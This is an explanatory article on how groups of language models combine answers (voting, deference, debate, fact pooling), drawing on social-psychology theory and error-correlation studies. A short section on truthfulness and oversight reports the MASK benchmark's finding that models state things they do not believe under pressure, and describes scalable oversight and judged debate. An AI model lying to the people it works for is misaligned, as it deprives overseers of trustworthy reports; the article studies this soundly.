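# Matching deliberation procedures to task type in groups of language models

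## What are the four procedures, and what are they being matched to?

Group deliberation among language models means putting one question to several AI models and combining what they write into a single answer. A language model is a program, such as GPT or Claude, that produces text in reply to text. Each running instance in a group is an agent, whether the agents are copies of one model or models from different companies. Developers build such groups because several attempts at a hard question are often more useful than one. For decades, social psychologists have compared how juries, committees and problem-solving teams reach a joint answer, and their results differ sharply with the kind of task. Whether the same holds for groups of models, and which procedure then suits which task, is a newer question. Most experiments on it date from 2023 or later.

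### One question, five agents

Suppose five agents get the same detailed description of an undated street photograph and have to say whether it was taken in 1921, 1926 or 1931. The right answer is 1931. Working separately, three answer 1926, one answers 1921 and one answers 1931.

In an independent vote, no agent sees another's answer, and the most common answer wins. Here that is 1926, which is wrong. The agent with the right answer may have had an excellent reason for it, but the vote doesn't take reasons into account.

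Deference means that the group adopts one member's answer. If the group knows that the fifth agent has the best record on old vehicles, it adopts that agent's answer, 1931. In *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, Pappu, El and colleagues (2026) borrow a distinction from the philosophy of authority between letting an expert's view replace one's own and weighing it as one more piece of evidence. Only the first is deference. A group that hears "1931" from its expert and settles on 1926 as a compromise has treated the expert's answer as evidence. Almost all the risk in deference comes from choosing the wrong member.

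In multi-agent debate, the agents read each other's answers and reasons, then answer again. Suppose the fifth agent wrote that the lorry at the kerb is a model that wasn't built before 1929. If the others check this against the description, they switch to 1931 and the final vote is correct. But three agents with fluent paragraphs about hats and shopfronts may instead persuade the fifth to change its answer. The debate then reaches the same wrong answer as the vote, using more computation.

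Pooling is any procedure that brings out facts known to only some agents before the group settles on an answer, for instance by having every agent first list what it knows. The example has to change to show this, because so far all five agents have had the same evidence. This time they get no description, only a vague note that the clothes and shopfronts look like the mid-1920s. One agent also learns that the picture shows a cinema called the Palace, and another learns from a town directory that the Palace opened in 1928. Neither fact dates the photograph, but together they rule out 1921 and 1926. All five agents start from 1926, so a vote is unanimous and wrong. There is no expert to defer to, and a debate helps only if both informed agents happen to mention what they learned.

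The other procedures struggle in this last case because they convey less of what each agent knows. A vote conveys only the name of one option, so two agents that each vote for 1926 pass on nothing about cinemas. *Multi-agent decision making* (2026) proves more generally that voting and debate are both less informative than direct access to everything the agents privately know. From here on, "pooling" means pooling facts. Statisticians use "opinion pooling" to mean combining probability estimates, which *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (2026) points out is demanding for a model, since each agent has to report exactly the probability that its own evidence implies.

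### The debate loop

The version of multi-agent debate that later experiments usually take as their reference comes from Du, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*. It runs like this:

1. Each agent receives the question and writes an answer with its reasoning, without seeing the others.
2. The program that runs the group copies the other agents' responses into each agent's next prompt, along with the original question.
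3. Each agent writes a new answer, which may or may not differ from its first.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat for a fixed number of rounds.
5. The most common answer in the last round becomes the group's answer.

Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, write this down in a way that makes the relation to voting exact. Call agent $i$'s answer after round $t$ of debate $y_{i,t}$, and let $V$ be the function that returns the most frequent answer in a list. With $N$ agents, the independent vote is

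$$V(y_{1,0}, y_{2,0}, \dots, y_{N,0})$$

and the result of a debate lasting $T$ rounds is

$$V(y_{1,T}, y_{2,T}, \dots, y_{N,T}),$$

where each $y_{i,t}$ depends on the question and on the answers from round $t-1$ that agent $i$ can see. In the basic design every agent sees every other. In sparse designs each sees only some, and in centralised ones a single agent collects the responses and writes the update. An independent vote is then just a debate with $T = 0$, and any difference in accuracy between the two expressions is the effect of the talking.

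Debate takes more computation than an independent vote, though. Five agents that each answer once and then debate for two rounds produce fifteen answers, while five independent voters produce five, so a fair test should use fifteen votes.

In 2023, Du and colleagues reported that three copies of GPT-3.5, a model now long out of date, showed better mathematical and strategic reasoning after two rounds of debate than one copy did alone, and made fewer false statements. They also saw groups converge on a wrong answer. The important comparison later was with a plain vote, and those results have been less favorable to debate. Choi and colleagues attribute most of the gain to the voting at the end, and *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026) found that debate between small models did not beat voting when both had the same budget of answers.

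"Voting" in this literature can mean a vote taken after discussion or a vote among agents that never talked. *Voting or Consensus?* (Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues, 2025) studies the first kind. Three agents running on Llama 3 discuss a problem for several turns and then vote, so they have already influenced each other. The study compares this with consensus rules, under which discussion continues until more than half, more than two thirds or all of the agents agree on one answer. Its results therefore compare ways of ending a discussion, and they are little evidence about agents that never talked. Papers use these terms so loosely that Tillmann (2025), in *Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving*, could not always tell whether different papers meant the same thing by "consensus" or by "majority voting".

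### Debate before a judge

The word "debate" causes more serious confusion because it also names an arrangement with almost the opposite logic. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed this other kind of debate as a way to train AI systems on tasks too complicated for a person to check directly. Two agents each answer a question, then take turns making short statements. A human judge reads the exchange and picks a winner. Since one agent's win is the other's loss, each tries only to win. The proposal rests on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

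In a debate among equals, agents are supposed to be open to changing their minds, because the group can improve on its first vote only if some of them do. In the judged debate that Irving and colleagues describe, an agent that abandons its line of argument loses. A judged debate fails if the judge cannot tell the better case from the more persuasive one, whereas a debate among equals has no judge and fails when members with wrong answers win over members with right ones. Because of these differences, evidence that one design works is not evidence that the other does.

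Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, explicitly distinguish "judge-mediated" debate from round-robin discussion that ends in a majority vote. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025) notes that some authors call the second kind multi-agent deliberation, which is a clearer name. The two procedures can also be combined. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argue assigned sides of a question before panels of three to seven judges, who then voted or deliberated among themselves.

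### What varies between tasks

Four features of the situation do most of the work in predicting which procedure will succeed.

One feature of a task is whether anyone can show that an answer is correct. Psychologists call a task intellective if it has an answer that people can demonstrate within a system they share, such as arithmetic, and judgmental if it depends on evaluation, taste or forecasting. The distinction depends on what the group can establish during the discussion, so forecasts count as judgmental even though their accuracy will be known later. Questions of pure recall are hard to classify. "In which year did this minor painter die?" has a true answer, but an agent that remembers it and has no reference book can only assert it, and the others can't tell the assertion from a confident mistake. The degree to which a member with the right answer can show the others that it is right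 is called demonstrability, and there is a large body of theory about it.

The members of a group may be about equally good at a task, which leaves no expert to follow, or one may be so much better that mixing in any other member's opinion is likely to make the answer worse. In a group of different models, the expert may change from one question to the next, because a model that is weaker overall can still be the only one to get a given question right.

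Information may be shared by all members of a group or split among them. Psychologists study the split case with a design called the hidden profile, in which the facts everyone has favour a wrong option and members can find the right one only by combining the facts they hold alone. In the control condition, called the full profile, every member has all the facts from the start. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) includes a task in which four agents choose where to evacuate people. All four receive the same seven facts: West City has hotels with supplies, East Town has shelter and volunteers, and North Hill has only a school without privacy and a mudslide across its walking trails. Each agent also receives one fact of its own. Two of these, when combined, imply that the bridge to West City is about to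 flood. The other two concern a supply truck that was heading for the tunnel to East Town and a massive fire that has blocked the tunnel. North Hill is therefore the right choice, but no agent can work that out from its own facts alone.

Finally, the members' errors may be independent or shared. Suppose five agents each get 30% of a set of yes-or-no questions wrong. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong on about 16% of the questions. If they all get the same questions wrong, the majority is wrong on 30%, and every vote is unanimous. Agents that run on the same model are likely to share more of their errors.

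The term "task type" is slightly misleading, because only the first feature belongs mainly to the task. On the same exam question, five identical copies of a model have equal expertise and probably share errors, while five different models have uneven expertise and errors that overlap less. So changing the members can change which procedure fits.

### Four yardsticks for a group

Whether a group did well depends on the baseline, and papers' baselines differ more than is clear from their abstracts. In the invented example below, five agents each answer 100 questions alone and get 50, 55, 60, 65 and 80 right. After they debate, the group gets 74 right.

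| Yardstick | Score to beat | The group's 74 |
|---|---|---|
| Average member | 62 | 12 above |
| Independent vote of the same five | 70 | 4 above |
| Best member | 80 | 6 below |
| At least one member correct | 92 | 18 below |

The first row is the most favorable to debate. The second isolates what discussion added. The third matters most to a buyer, because the 80-point model alone would have been cheaper and better. The last counts the questions that at least one member got right alone, so it measures how much knowledge the group had but didn't use.

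The first and third rows come from research on people. In *When None of Us Perform Better than All of Us Together*, Meslec, Curşeu and colleagues (2014) say a group shows weak synergy if it beats its average member and strong synergy if it beats its best member. Pappu and colleagues also count a tie with the best member as strong synergy. In the first of the 2014 experiments, 48 groups of about three students ranked twelve objects by their value for surviving a plane crash in northern Canada. On average, the groups scored 0.2 points below their average member, practically a tie, and 5.5 points below their best member.

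Pappu and colleagues' results on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, show how much the judgment of a team of models depends on what it is compared with. They tested a team of four models on 100 of the exam's text-only questions. Free discussion got 28% right, twice the 14% from a majority vote and about the same as the best single model's 29%. But at least one member was right on 47.5% of the questions, and the team's score was 41% below that, the largest gap on any of the five machine-learning benchmarks in the study and the figure given in the abstract. When the researchers told the team which member was strongest on each question, it got 36%, clearly above the best single model but still well below 47.5%. These results support the claim that "teams fail to match their expert" only if the expert is whichever member is best on each question.

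That bound may overstate what a procedure can achieve on multiple-choice tests. If five agents guess at random among four options, at least one will be right on 76% of questions, but no procedure could tell which guess was correct. Luck also inflates the best member's lead, though less so, if that member is chosen using the same questions as the comparison.

### Truthfulness and oversight

A group's truthfulness depends on whether its final answer is true. The benchmark *TruthfulQA* (2021) counts an answer as truthful if it avoids asserting a false statement, so "I don't know" is truthful. By that standard, a group that never agrees and therefore never answers is perfectly truthful. Most experiments on groups require the group to choose an answer and score it against an answer key, so in practice they measure accuracy.

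Honesty is separate from accuracy, so five honest agents can agree on something false. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) defines a lie as a statement that differs from what the model believes, made so that someone will accept it, and establishes the belief by asking again without pressure. Across 27 models, accuracy rose strongly with the computing power used in training, while honesty tended to fall. When an agent in a debate switches to the majority view, readers cannot tell from the transcript alone whether it was persuaded or merely went along.

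Oversight here means supervising AI systems whose work the supervisor cannot fully check. The usual term is scalable oversight, which *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes as research on how less capable systems might oversee and control more capable ones. The supervisor, whether a person or a weaker model, has to rely on the record a procedure produces, which may be a tally of votes, a transcript or a list of facts. A unanimous tally from five copies of one model may amount to little more than one opinion. Debate before a judge is the procedure researchers designed for oversight. It remains a research method so far. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (October 2026) reports no documented case of a leading AI laboratory using a scalable oversight protocol in production.

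## Why should the type of task decide how a group decides?

On some tasks a group succeeds if one member does, while on others it needs everyone. The psychologist Ivan Steiner classified group tasks on this basis in 1972. On an additive task, such as shovelling snow, the result is the sum of what the members do. On a conjunctive task, such as climbing while roped together, the weakest member limits the group. On a disjunctive task, the group has to settle on one member's answer, so in principle it can do as well as its best member. Steiner also distinguished divisible tasks, which members can split up, from unitary ones, which they can't. A single exam question put to five language models is usually unitary and disjunctive.

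Jorgensen (1973) used multiple-choice questions to test Steiner's model of group performance, which fits on one line:

actual productivity = potential productivity − process losses

Potential productivity is what the group would achieve if it used its members' abilities perfectly. For an exam question, that is the at-least-one-correct bound from the previous section. Process losses are whatever keeps the group below it, such as a correct member who stays quiet. But the equation doesn't predict the size of these losses. Predicting it requires a model of how a group gets from disagreement to a single answer, and James Davis proposed a general form for such models in 1973.

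### From a split of opinion to a group answer

Davis's theory of social decision schemes starts from the members' opinions before they talk. Tindale and Winget (2017), in *Learning While Deciding in Groups*, illustrate it with a six-person jury, which can split in seven ways, from six votes for guilty to none. If 40% of potential jurors lean towards guilty and the court picks six at random, we can calculate the chance of each split. A social decision scheme then gives the probability of each verdict for every split. If four votes are enough for either verdict and evenly divided juries acquit, only 18% of juries convict, although 40% of potential jurors lean towards guilty.

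When answers are simply right or wrong, the theory reduces to one formula. Let $n$ be the number of members, $p$ the chance that a member is right alone, and $k$ the number who are right before discussion. Let $d_k$ be the chance that the group ends up right when $k$ members start out right. Then

$$P(\text{group correct}) = \sum_{k=0}^{n} \binom{n}{k} p^k (1-p)^{n-k} d_k.$$

Everything before $d_k$ gives the chance of starting with $k$ correct members. The scheme itself is the list of values $d_0, d_1, \dots, d_n$. In the simplest schemes each of these is 0 or 1. Under truth wins, one correct member is enough. Under truth-supported wins, the group needs two, and under a majority scheme it needs more than half. For five members who are each right 40% of the time, the calculation looks like this:

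| Members right at the start | Chance of this start | $d_k$, truth wins | $d_k$, truth-supported wins | $d_k$, majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.8% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 25.9% | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 34.6% | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 23.0% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 7.7% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1.0% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Group correct** | | **92%** | **66%** | **32%** |

The same five people score from 32% to 92%, depending only on how the group treats a correct minority. Under the majority scheme, they do worse than a single member, but if each were right 60% of the time, the same scheme would raise the group's score to 68%. Majorities strengthen whichever way the members already lean, which helps explain why neither groups nor individuals are wiser in general. Kerr, MacCoun and Kramer (1996), in *Bias in Judgment*, reviewed studies of whether groups or individuals are more biased and found no clear pattern.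 Their analysis with Davis's model suggested that the answer depends above all on how the group reaches its judgment.

A high $p$ also leaves an experiment little room to show a benefit from discussion. If each member is right 90% of the time and errors are independent, a majority vote of five is right on just over 99% of questions, so even a perfect discussion could add less than one percentage point. Strong models on easy benchmarks are in roughly this position, so finding no benefit from debate there is weak evidence that debate doesn't work.

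It is a large assumption that language models make errors independently. Suppose that on half the questions all five agents are right together or wrong together, while on the other half their errors are independent. Each agent is still right 40% of the time, but the group is now right 66% of the time under truth wins, 53% under truth-supported wins and 36% under the majority scheme. If the agents share all their errors, the group is right 40% of the time under every scheme in the table. Researchers can avoid the assumption by counting how many agents were right before each discussion and estimating $d_k$ from how often groups that started with $k$ right agents ended up right.

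A scheme that predicts groups' decisions on one task may fail on another. White, Hafenbrädl and colleagues (2011), in *Are groups more likely to defer choice than their members?*, reanalysed data from 74 groups of three who had to hire one of three job candidates or nobody. A plurality scheme, in which the option with most initial support wins and chance settles ties, predicted that about 9 groups would hire nobody, but 31 did. A better scheme assumed that a group would hire nobody if even one member preferred that, and that half of all three-way disagreements would also end with nobody hired. It predicted 36.5, close enough for a statistical test not to reject it. White and colleagues then had visitors to a university open day, mostly children, choose boats for an imaginary voyage. This second scheme predicted 71% of those groups' choices, while plurality predicted more than 80%. Members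 of the hiring groups had received different information about the candidates, whereas everyone at the open day had the same facts about the boats, so the best scheme may have changed with the distribution of information as well as with the task.

### What it takes to prove an answer to a group

Davis's framework leaves open which scheme a group will follow. Patrick Laughlin proposed in 1980 that this depends on how demonstrable the task's answer is, and he placed tasks on a line from intellective (most demonstrable) to judgmental (least demonstrable). In their 2013 review *Group Cognition*, Levine and Smith put algebra near the intellective end and mock jury verdicts near the judgmental end. Most tasks fall in between.

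In 1986 Laughlin and Alan Ellis set out four conditions that together make an answer demonstrable:

1. The members share a system, such as arithmetic or the vocabulary of a language, within which the question has an answer.
2. They have enough information to work out the answer within that system.
3. Members who are wrong can recognise a correct solution when someone presents it.
4. Members who are right are able and motivated to show the others why.

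In the earlier example of the street photograph, one agent out of five dated the picture correctly from a model of lorry that wasn't built before 1929. The shared system there is little more than the rule that a photograph can't show something that doesn't exist yet. The description has to be detailed enough to identify the lorry. The four agents with wrong answers have to know its date or be able to look it up, and the fifth has to write out the argument instead of just repeating "1931". If the others have never heard of the lorry and can't look it up, the third condition fails, because they can't check the argument even though it is sound.

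So demonstrability depends on the members as well as the task, as Levine and Smith stress. It also depends on what kind of task the members think they have. Levine and Smith cite an experiment in which groups concentrated less on facts everyone already knew when the researchers presented the task as having a provable answer. *Group Problem Solving*, a set of lecture notes from the University of Oregon, lists treating an intellective task as a matter for decision among the typical problems of groups. A group that votes on the answer to a sum makes this mistake. The wording of a prompt could similarly affect how models treat a task.

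### Which schemes fitted which tasks

The most direct evidence comes from a study that gave the same groups two different tasks. In *Social decision schemes of the same four-person groups*, Laughlin, Kerr and colleagues (1976) had 501 female high-school students take two tests alone, then retake them either in groups of four or, as controls, alone. The Remote Associates Test gives three words, such as "cottage", "Swiss" and "cake", and asks for a fourth that goes with all of them. Once somebody says "cheese", the others can see that it fits. The researchers compared ten decision schemes, and one representing "truth wins" fitted the results best.

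On the other test, the Otis test of general mental ability, a single correct member faced strong pressure to conform. Groups did well when three or four members knew the answer, and they gained something from working together when two knew it or nobody did. Whether a lone correct member prevails matters a good deal to the score, because in a group of four whose members are each right 40% of the time, exactly one is right on 35% of questions. The same groups took both tests, so differences between people can't explain why the schemes differed.

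An earlier experiment with older students supports the same conclusion. In *Group size, member ability, and social decision schemes on an intellective task* (1975), 510 college students took part of a difficult test of concept mastery alone, then took it again either in groups of two to five or alone as controls. Of nine schemes specified in advance, truth-supported wins fit the group results best, especially for larger groups and groups of high ability. A mixed scheme that the researchers had derived from 240 earlier groups fit even better. It combined truth-supported wins with pressure against a lone correct member and some chance of reaching the correct answer when no member had started with it.

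Levine and Smith attribute the difference between the tests to how obvious a correct answer is once someone has said it. On algebra and insight puzzles, one correct member is enough for the group to get the answer right, a pattern called "truth wins". On vocabulary, general knowledge and analogies, where a right answer is harder to recognise, the correct member needs a supporter. This matters for language models because many of their benchmarks test knowledge. A second copy of the same model adds much less independent evidence than a second person who remembers the same fact, even though the rest of the group sees two votes in both cases.

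On judgmental tasks the number of supporters counts for more. Tindale and Winget report that a majority or plurality scheme describes most such groups, and that a two-thirds majority scheme describes mock juries in criminal cases. Levine and Smith list four possible reasons why large factions win:

- They have more arguments and more speaking time.
- They can reward or punish the others.
- People in a minority start to doubt themselves.
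- Members who want to finish see that the largest faction is closest to agreement.

However, juries lean towards acquittal when their instructions include the standard of reasonable doubt. Evenly divided juries often acquit, and so do some in which only a sizable minority favours acquittal. MacCoun and Kerr (1988), as described by Tindale and Winget, found that this lean disappears without the instruction, so an organiser can change a group's decision scheme with one sentence.

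Many real tasks have a part that members can prove and a part that they can't. In Laughlin's rule-finding experiments, the experimenter turns over a card that obeys a hidden rule, say the four of diamonds, and the group has to find the rule by trying other cards. "Diamonds" and "fours" both fit so far, and no argument can settle which to test first. But if the group plays the four of spades and the experimenter rejects it, everyone can see that "fours" is wrong. *Collective Versus Individual Induction* (Laughlin, VanderStoep and Hollingshead, 1991) compared groups of four with four people working separately on problems of this kind. The groups did as well as the second-best individual at finding correct rules, and as well as the best at rejecting rules that the evidence had already ruled out. Discussion may therefore be more dependable for eliminating errors than for choosing among the remaining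 answers.

Groups can also do better than any scheme in the table allows. All three set $d_0$ to zero, so under them a group can't find an answer that no member brought to it. In *Groups perform better than the best individuals on letters-to-numbers problems* (2006), people had to work out which of ten letters stood for which of ten numbers by proposing equations and getting feedback. Groups of three, four and five solved the code in fewer trials than the best of an equal number of individuals. This is strong synergy on a task with many steps, where one member's partial result can help another in ways that a scheme based only on final answers doesn't capture.

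Groups also fail on questions with provable answers. People often judge "A and B" to be more likely than A alone, which breaks a basic law of probability. Tindale found in 1993 that groups made this mistake more often than individuals, and that members who made it had more influence than members who avoided it. On similar problems that don't tempt people into the error, groups did better than individuals. Tindale and Winget's explanation is that the members shared a mistaken way of thinking about the problem, and that answers fitting a group's shared thinking have an advantage whether or not they're true.

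The theory has weaknesses even as an account of people. When a group's results fit the "truth wins" model, a correct member may have proved the answer, or may simply have been the most confident. *The potential for effective reasoning guides children's preference for small group discussion* (2022) cites studies in which the strength of the argument, rather than the speaker's confidence, predicted whether the majority changed its mind. But Aramovich and Larson (2013), in *Strategic demonstration of problem solutions by groups*, point out that few studies had watched groups closely enough to know how often correct members demonstrate that their answers are right. The task categories of Steiner, Laughlin and others are also too broad, according to *The Task Space* (2026), which adds that researchers don't agree on which dimensions matter most. Demonstrability is still the dimension most clearly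 linked to the choice between voting and talking, but it is unlikely to be enough on its own.

### Four predictions for groups of models

Applied to the four procedures, the theory gives four predictions that experiments on language models can test.

1. Where members can demonstrate the answer, discussion beats an independent vote, and a correct minority prevails. In a group of five, both truth wins and truth-supported wins rescue the questions on which exactly two members are right, and a majority vote loses them. Bang and Frith (2017), in *Making better decisions in groups*, attribute the success of discussion in small groups to members testing the evidence behind each opinion. The prediction is false if discussion on mathematics or logic scores no higher than a vote with the same number of generated answers. It is also in trouble if lone correct agents win their groups over no more often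 than lone wrong ones do, because then the agents' changes of mind have nothing to do with the truth.

2. Where members can't demonstrate the answer, an independent vote does as well as discussion, and so does an average if the answer is a number. Human groups on such tasks mostly end up where their largest faction began, so counting first opinions gives nearly the same result without the talking. Hastie and Kameda's 2005 comparison of decision rules also favours simple majorities. Evidence against the prediction would be forecasts on which agents with identical information become more accurate by talking, and gain more than they would from some extra independent forecasts.

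3. Where the group knows that one member is better, it matches that member. The formula can't express this, because it counts correct members without asking which ones they are. Suppose one agent is right 80% of the time and the other four 40%. If their errors are independent, at least three of the five are right on only 46% of questions, whereas following the strong agent gives 80%. The human evidence for this prediction is mixed. Tindale and Winget report that people weigh their own opinion more than twice as heavily as advice, though they discount known experts less. A refutation would be a group that scores below its best member after someone has told it who that is. If the group doesn't know, a low score may only mean that it picked the wrong expert.

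4. Where the members hold different facts and no one has enough of them, voting fails, and discussion helps only if the unshared facts surface. In a hidden profile usually nobody starts out right, so all three schemes in the table give the group no chance. Discussion has to produce an answer that no member brought, and people tend to discuss what they all know already, as hidden-profile studies have found since 1985. The first half of the prediction is false if independent votes do as well in a hidden profile as in the full profile. The second half is false if discussion improves the answers even when the transcripts show that the decisive facts never came up.

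Forecasting shows that the type of task alone doesn't determine which of these predictions applies. When several agents have read the same news, the second prediction applies, and discussion should add little. When each has read a different report, the fourth applies, and a vote leaves out most of what they know.

### Why the conditions might fail for language models

Laughlin and Ellis wrote their conditions for people. Language models might meet these conditions less often than people do, or might meet them formally without benefiting.

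Copies of one model easily meet the first condition because they have the same training and so share the same concepts, including mistaken ones. If they share a false belief, the agents will find an argument for it convincing, much as Tindale's groups did with false beliefs about probability.

The second condition depends on the agents' tools. If the agents can run code or look things up, any of them can check a claim that they could otherwise only argue about. The same question, given to the same models, may therefore be close to judgmental in one experiment and intellective in another.

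Recognising a correct solution may be the hardest condition to meet. An agent that got a problem wrong may lack the knowledge it needs to check another agent's solution, even though checking a proof is often easier than finding one. Language models also write fluently whether they're right or wrong, so a bad argument may not look weak. Of the four advantages of a large faction, the first carries over directly to models. When three of four agents are wrong, the next prompt contains three arguments for the wrong answer and one for the right one. It's less certain that the other three advantages carry over. Agents in a typical experiment can't reward or punish each other, but models trained on human writing and human ratings may still tend to side with a majority.

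The fourth condition is that correct members are able and motivated to show why they are right. A model may produce the right answer from memory and then justify it poorly, which gives the others good reason to reject it. Its training may also have made it quick to agree. People in a meeting speak in turn, so someone with a proof can keep defending it until the others understand. In the standard debate loop, all agents revise at once. A lone correct agent first reads the others' objections in the same round that they read its argument, so it may give up the right answer just as another agent adopts it.

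## When is a vote enough?

In an independent vote, no agent has to explain its answer or recognise a sound argument. Voting works if the right answer turns up more often than any particular wrong one and the agents don't all go wrong on the same questions. According to the theory of group tasks, voting should be good enough for judgmental tasks but second best when a member with the right answer can prove it. Yet when researchers compared voting with debate on seven benchmarks, voting had its largest advantage on plain arithmetic.

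### Condorcet's theorem

The mathematical case for voting goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet, who published it in 1785. Shapley and Grofman (1984), in *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies*, state it for a group of $n$ members, with $n$ odd, that chooses between two equally likely options by simple majority. If each member is right with probability $p$ and the members' errors are independent, the chance that the group is right is

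$$M = \sum_{h=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{h} p^h (1-p)^{n-h}.$$

By the earlier formula for group accuracy under majority voting, five members who are each right 60% of the time reach 68%. When each member's accuracy $p$ is above one half, group accuracy $M$ rises with group size and approaches certainty, so members who are right 60% of the time reach 85% in a group of 25 and 98% in a group of 101. When $p$ is below one half, larger groups do worse, and 101 members who are each right 40% of the time reach only 2%. Agents that hold only fragments of the evidence are roughly in this position, since a vote makes their shared misreading more likely to prevail.

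With more than two options, the right answer can win with less than half the votes. Choi and colleagues prove that if each agent is more likely to give the right answer than any other single answer, a large enough vote among independent agents will almost certainly pick it. So a vote also depends on how the wrong answers are distributed. Mistakes in a long sum scatter over many numbers, so even a few correct answers can outnumber any single wrong one. Voting works less well on a multiple-choice question with one tempting wrong option, because most agents that make a mistake choose that option.

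Equal votes are best only when members are about equally good. Shapley and Grofman consider a group in which two members are right 90% of the time and three are right 60% of the time. A simple majority is right on 87.7% of questions, which is worse than following one of the strong members. A weighted vote reaches 92.7%, because the weak members then matter only when the strong ones disagree. The best weight for a member who is right with probability $p$ is proportional to $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, so each strong member's vote should count about 5.4 times as much as a weak member's. When skills differ less, a simple majority can still be the best rule, as it is for three members who are right 60%, 65% and 70% of the time. If the middle member's accuracy drops to 55%, the group should follow its best member instead.

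### Majority rules among people

Hastie and Kameda (2005), in *The Robust Beauty of Majority Rules in Group Decisions*, compared nine decision rules. According to Cognition and Culture's *Long live the majority!*, a short 2006 account of the work, simulated members used imperfect cues to guess which of ten patches held the most resources, and the researchers combined their guesses by each rule. Two rules did best over a wide range of conditions, averaging the members' estimates and choosing the option with the most votes (a plurality vote). Both regularly beat following the member with the best record. The plurality vote was about as accurate as averaging but took much less work, because each member had to name only one patch instead of estimating all ten. In a version with psychology students, following the best member never beat the plurality vote.

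Two features of this study limit how far it applies to groups of models. The group members never talked, so the study compares ways of counting votes and doesn't test discussion. They were also equally expert, so there was little to gain from following the best one.

Some groups require more than a simple majority, which usually makes them less accurate. In *Group Performance Depends on the Majority Rule*, Sorkin, West and Robinson (1998) showed each person a noisy display and asked whether it contained a signal. Groups of five and seven did best when a simple majority of yes votes was enough, worse under stricter rules and worst when yes had to be unanimous. For example, suppose five members each notice 70% of signals and raise a false alarm on 30% of blank displays, and half the displays contain a signal. A simple majority is right on 84% of displays, a four-out-of-five rule on 75% and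 a unanimous rule on 58%. The unanimous group almost never raises a false alarm, but it misses 83% of the signals. Members can compensate for a strict rule by saying yes more readily, and some participants in the experiment did.

### When agents make the same mistakes

Independence is the assumption that language models violate most clearly. A simple formula covers the earlier case of agents that share their errors on half the questions. If all the agents give the same answer on a share $c$ of questions, right with probability $p$, and err independently on the rest, the vote is right with probability

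$$P = c\,p + (1-c)\,M.$$

For five agents with $p = 0.6$, raising $c$ from 0 to 0.5 lowers accuracy from 68% to 64%. Adding agents raises only $M$, so at $c = 0.5$ accuracy can't exceed 80%, however many agents vote. In this model $c$ is also the correlation between any two agents' errors, which researchers can measure.

The formula still overestimates how well voting does, because it treats all the questions outside the shared part as equally hard. Suppose instead that each of five agents is right 90% of the time on half the questions and 30% of the time on the other half, and that their errors are otherwise independent. Their average accuracy is 60% again. The correlation between two agents' errors is 0.375, for which the formula gives 65%. But the majority is right on only 58% of questions, slightly fewer than one agent alone, because on the hard half it is right only 16% of the time,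 compared with 30% for a single agent. So the correlation between pairs isn't enough to predict how well a vote will do. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, proves a related result: for three or more models, pairwise correlations don't determine how often all of them are wrong together.

Measurements from 2025 and 2026 all show large overlaps in models' errors. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) analysed the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong options at random. Some of this overlap may come from options that would mislead anyone. More accurate models also shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures,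 which is more worrying for anyone assembling a group.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, converts the overlap into a number of independent votes. If $k$ models have an average error correlation of $\bar\phi$, their effective number is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\bar\phi}.$$

Nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Their average correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. At that correlation, no panel of any size would be equivalent to more than 2.6. The panel was right on 72% of items. Kohli estimates that judges with the same individual accuracy but independent errors would have reached about 94%. The formula for $P$ gives roughly 84% for these figures, so the panel did far worse than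 even a correlated group would if difficulty were evenly spread. Human disagreement about the items explained less than 14% of the shortfall on this dataset, which suggests that some questions are hard for the models but not for people.

Unanimity is also weaker evidence than it seems. On the 319 items where all nine judges agreed, they were right 91% of the time. Nine independent judges of the same quality would almost never all agree on a wrong answer. However, the answer key is the majority opinion of 100 people, so some of the panel's "wrong" answers on ambiguous items may be defensible.

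Large mixed panels rarely do better than their best member:

| Panel | Task | Majority vote | Best member |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine models (Kohli) | Does one sentence follow from another? (MNLI) | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| Nine models (Kohli) | The same task on other texts (SNLI) | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| Nine models (Kohli) | Which of two explanations is likelier? (AlphaNLI) | 88.7% | 91.2% |
| Fifteen models (Colombian law) | Questions on Colombian law | 84.3% | 90.5% |

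The last row comes from *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), which found that models with wrong answers chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one of the fifteen models was right on 98.4% of the questions. Chen's results on other tasks were similar. Across all 455 trios drawn from 15 mid-2026 models, a majority vote scored on average 10 percentage points below the trio's best member on a hard benchmark and 2 points below on an easier mix. These losses reflect both shared errors and unequal skill, since two weaker models can outvote a strong one. In every case, the researchers knew which member was best only because they had an answer key.

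Mixing models helps when they are about equally good. In Chen's data, the error correlation was 0.80 between repeated answers from one model and 0.42 between answers from different models of similar accuracy. Three different models beat three samples from the single best one by 2.7 points on average, and the gain was positive in all 60 ways of splitting the samples. The gain was smaller and not statistically significant on a mathematics benchmark where the models' errors overlapped more.

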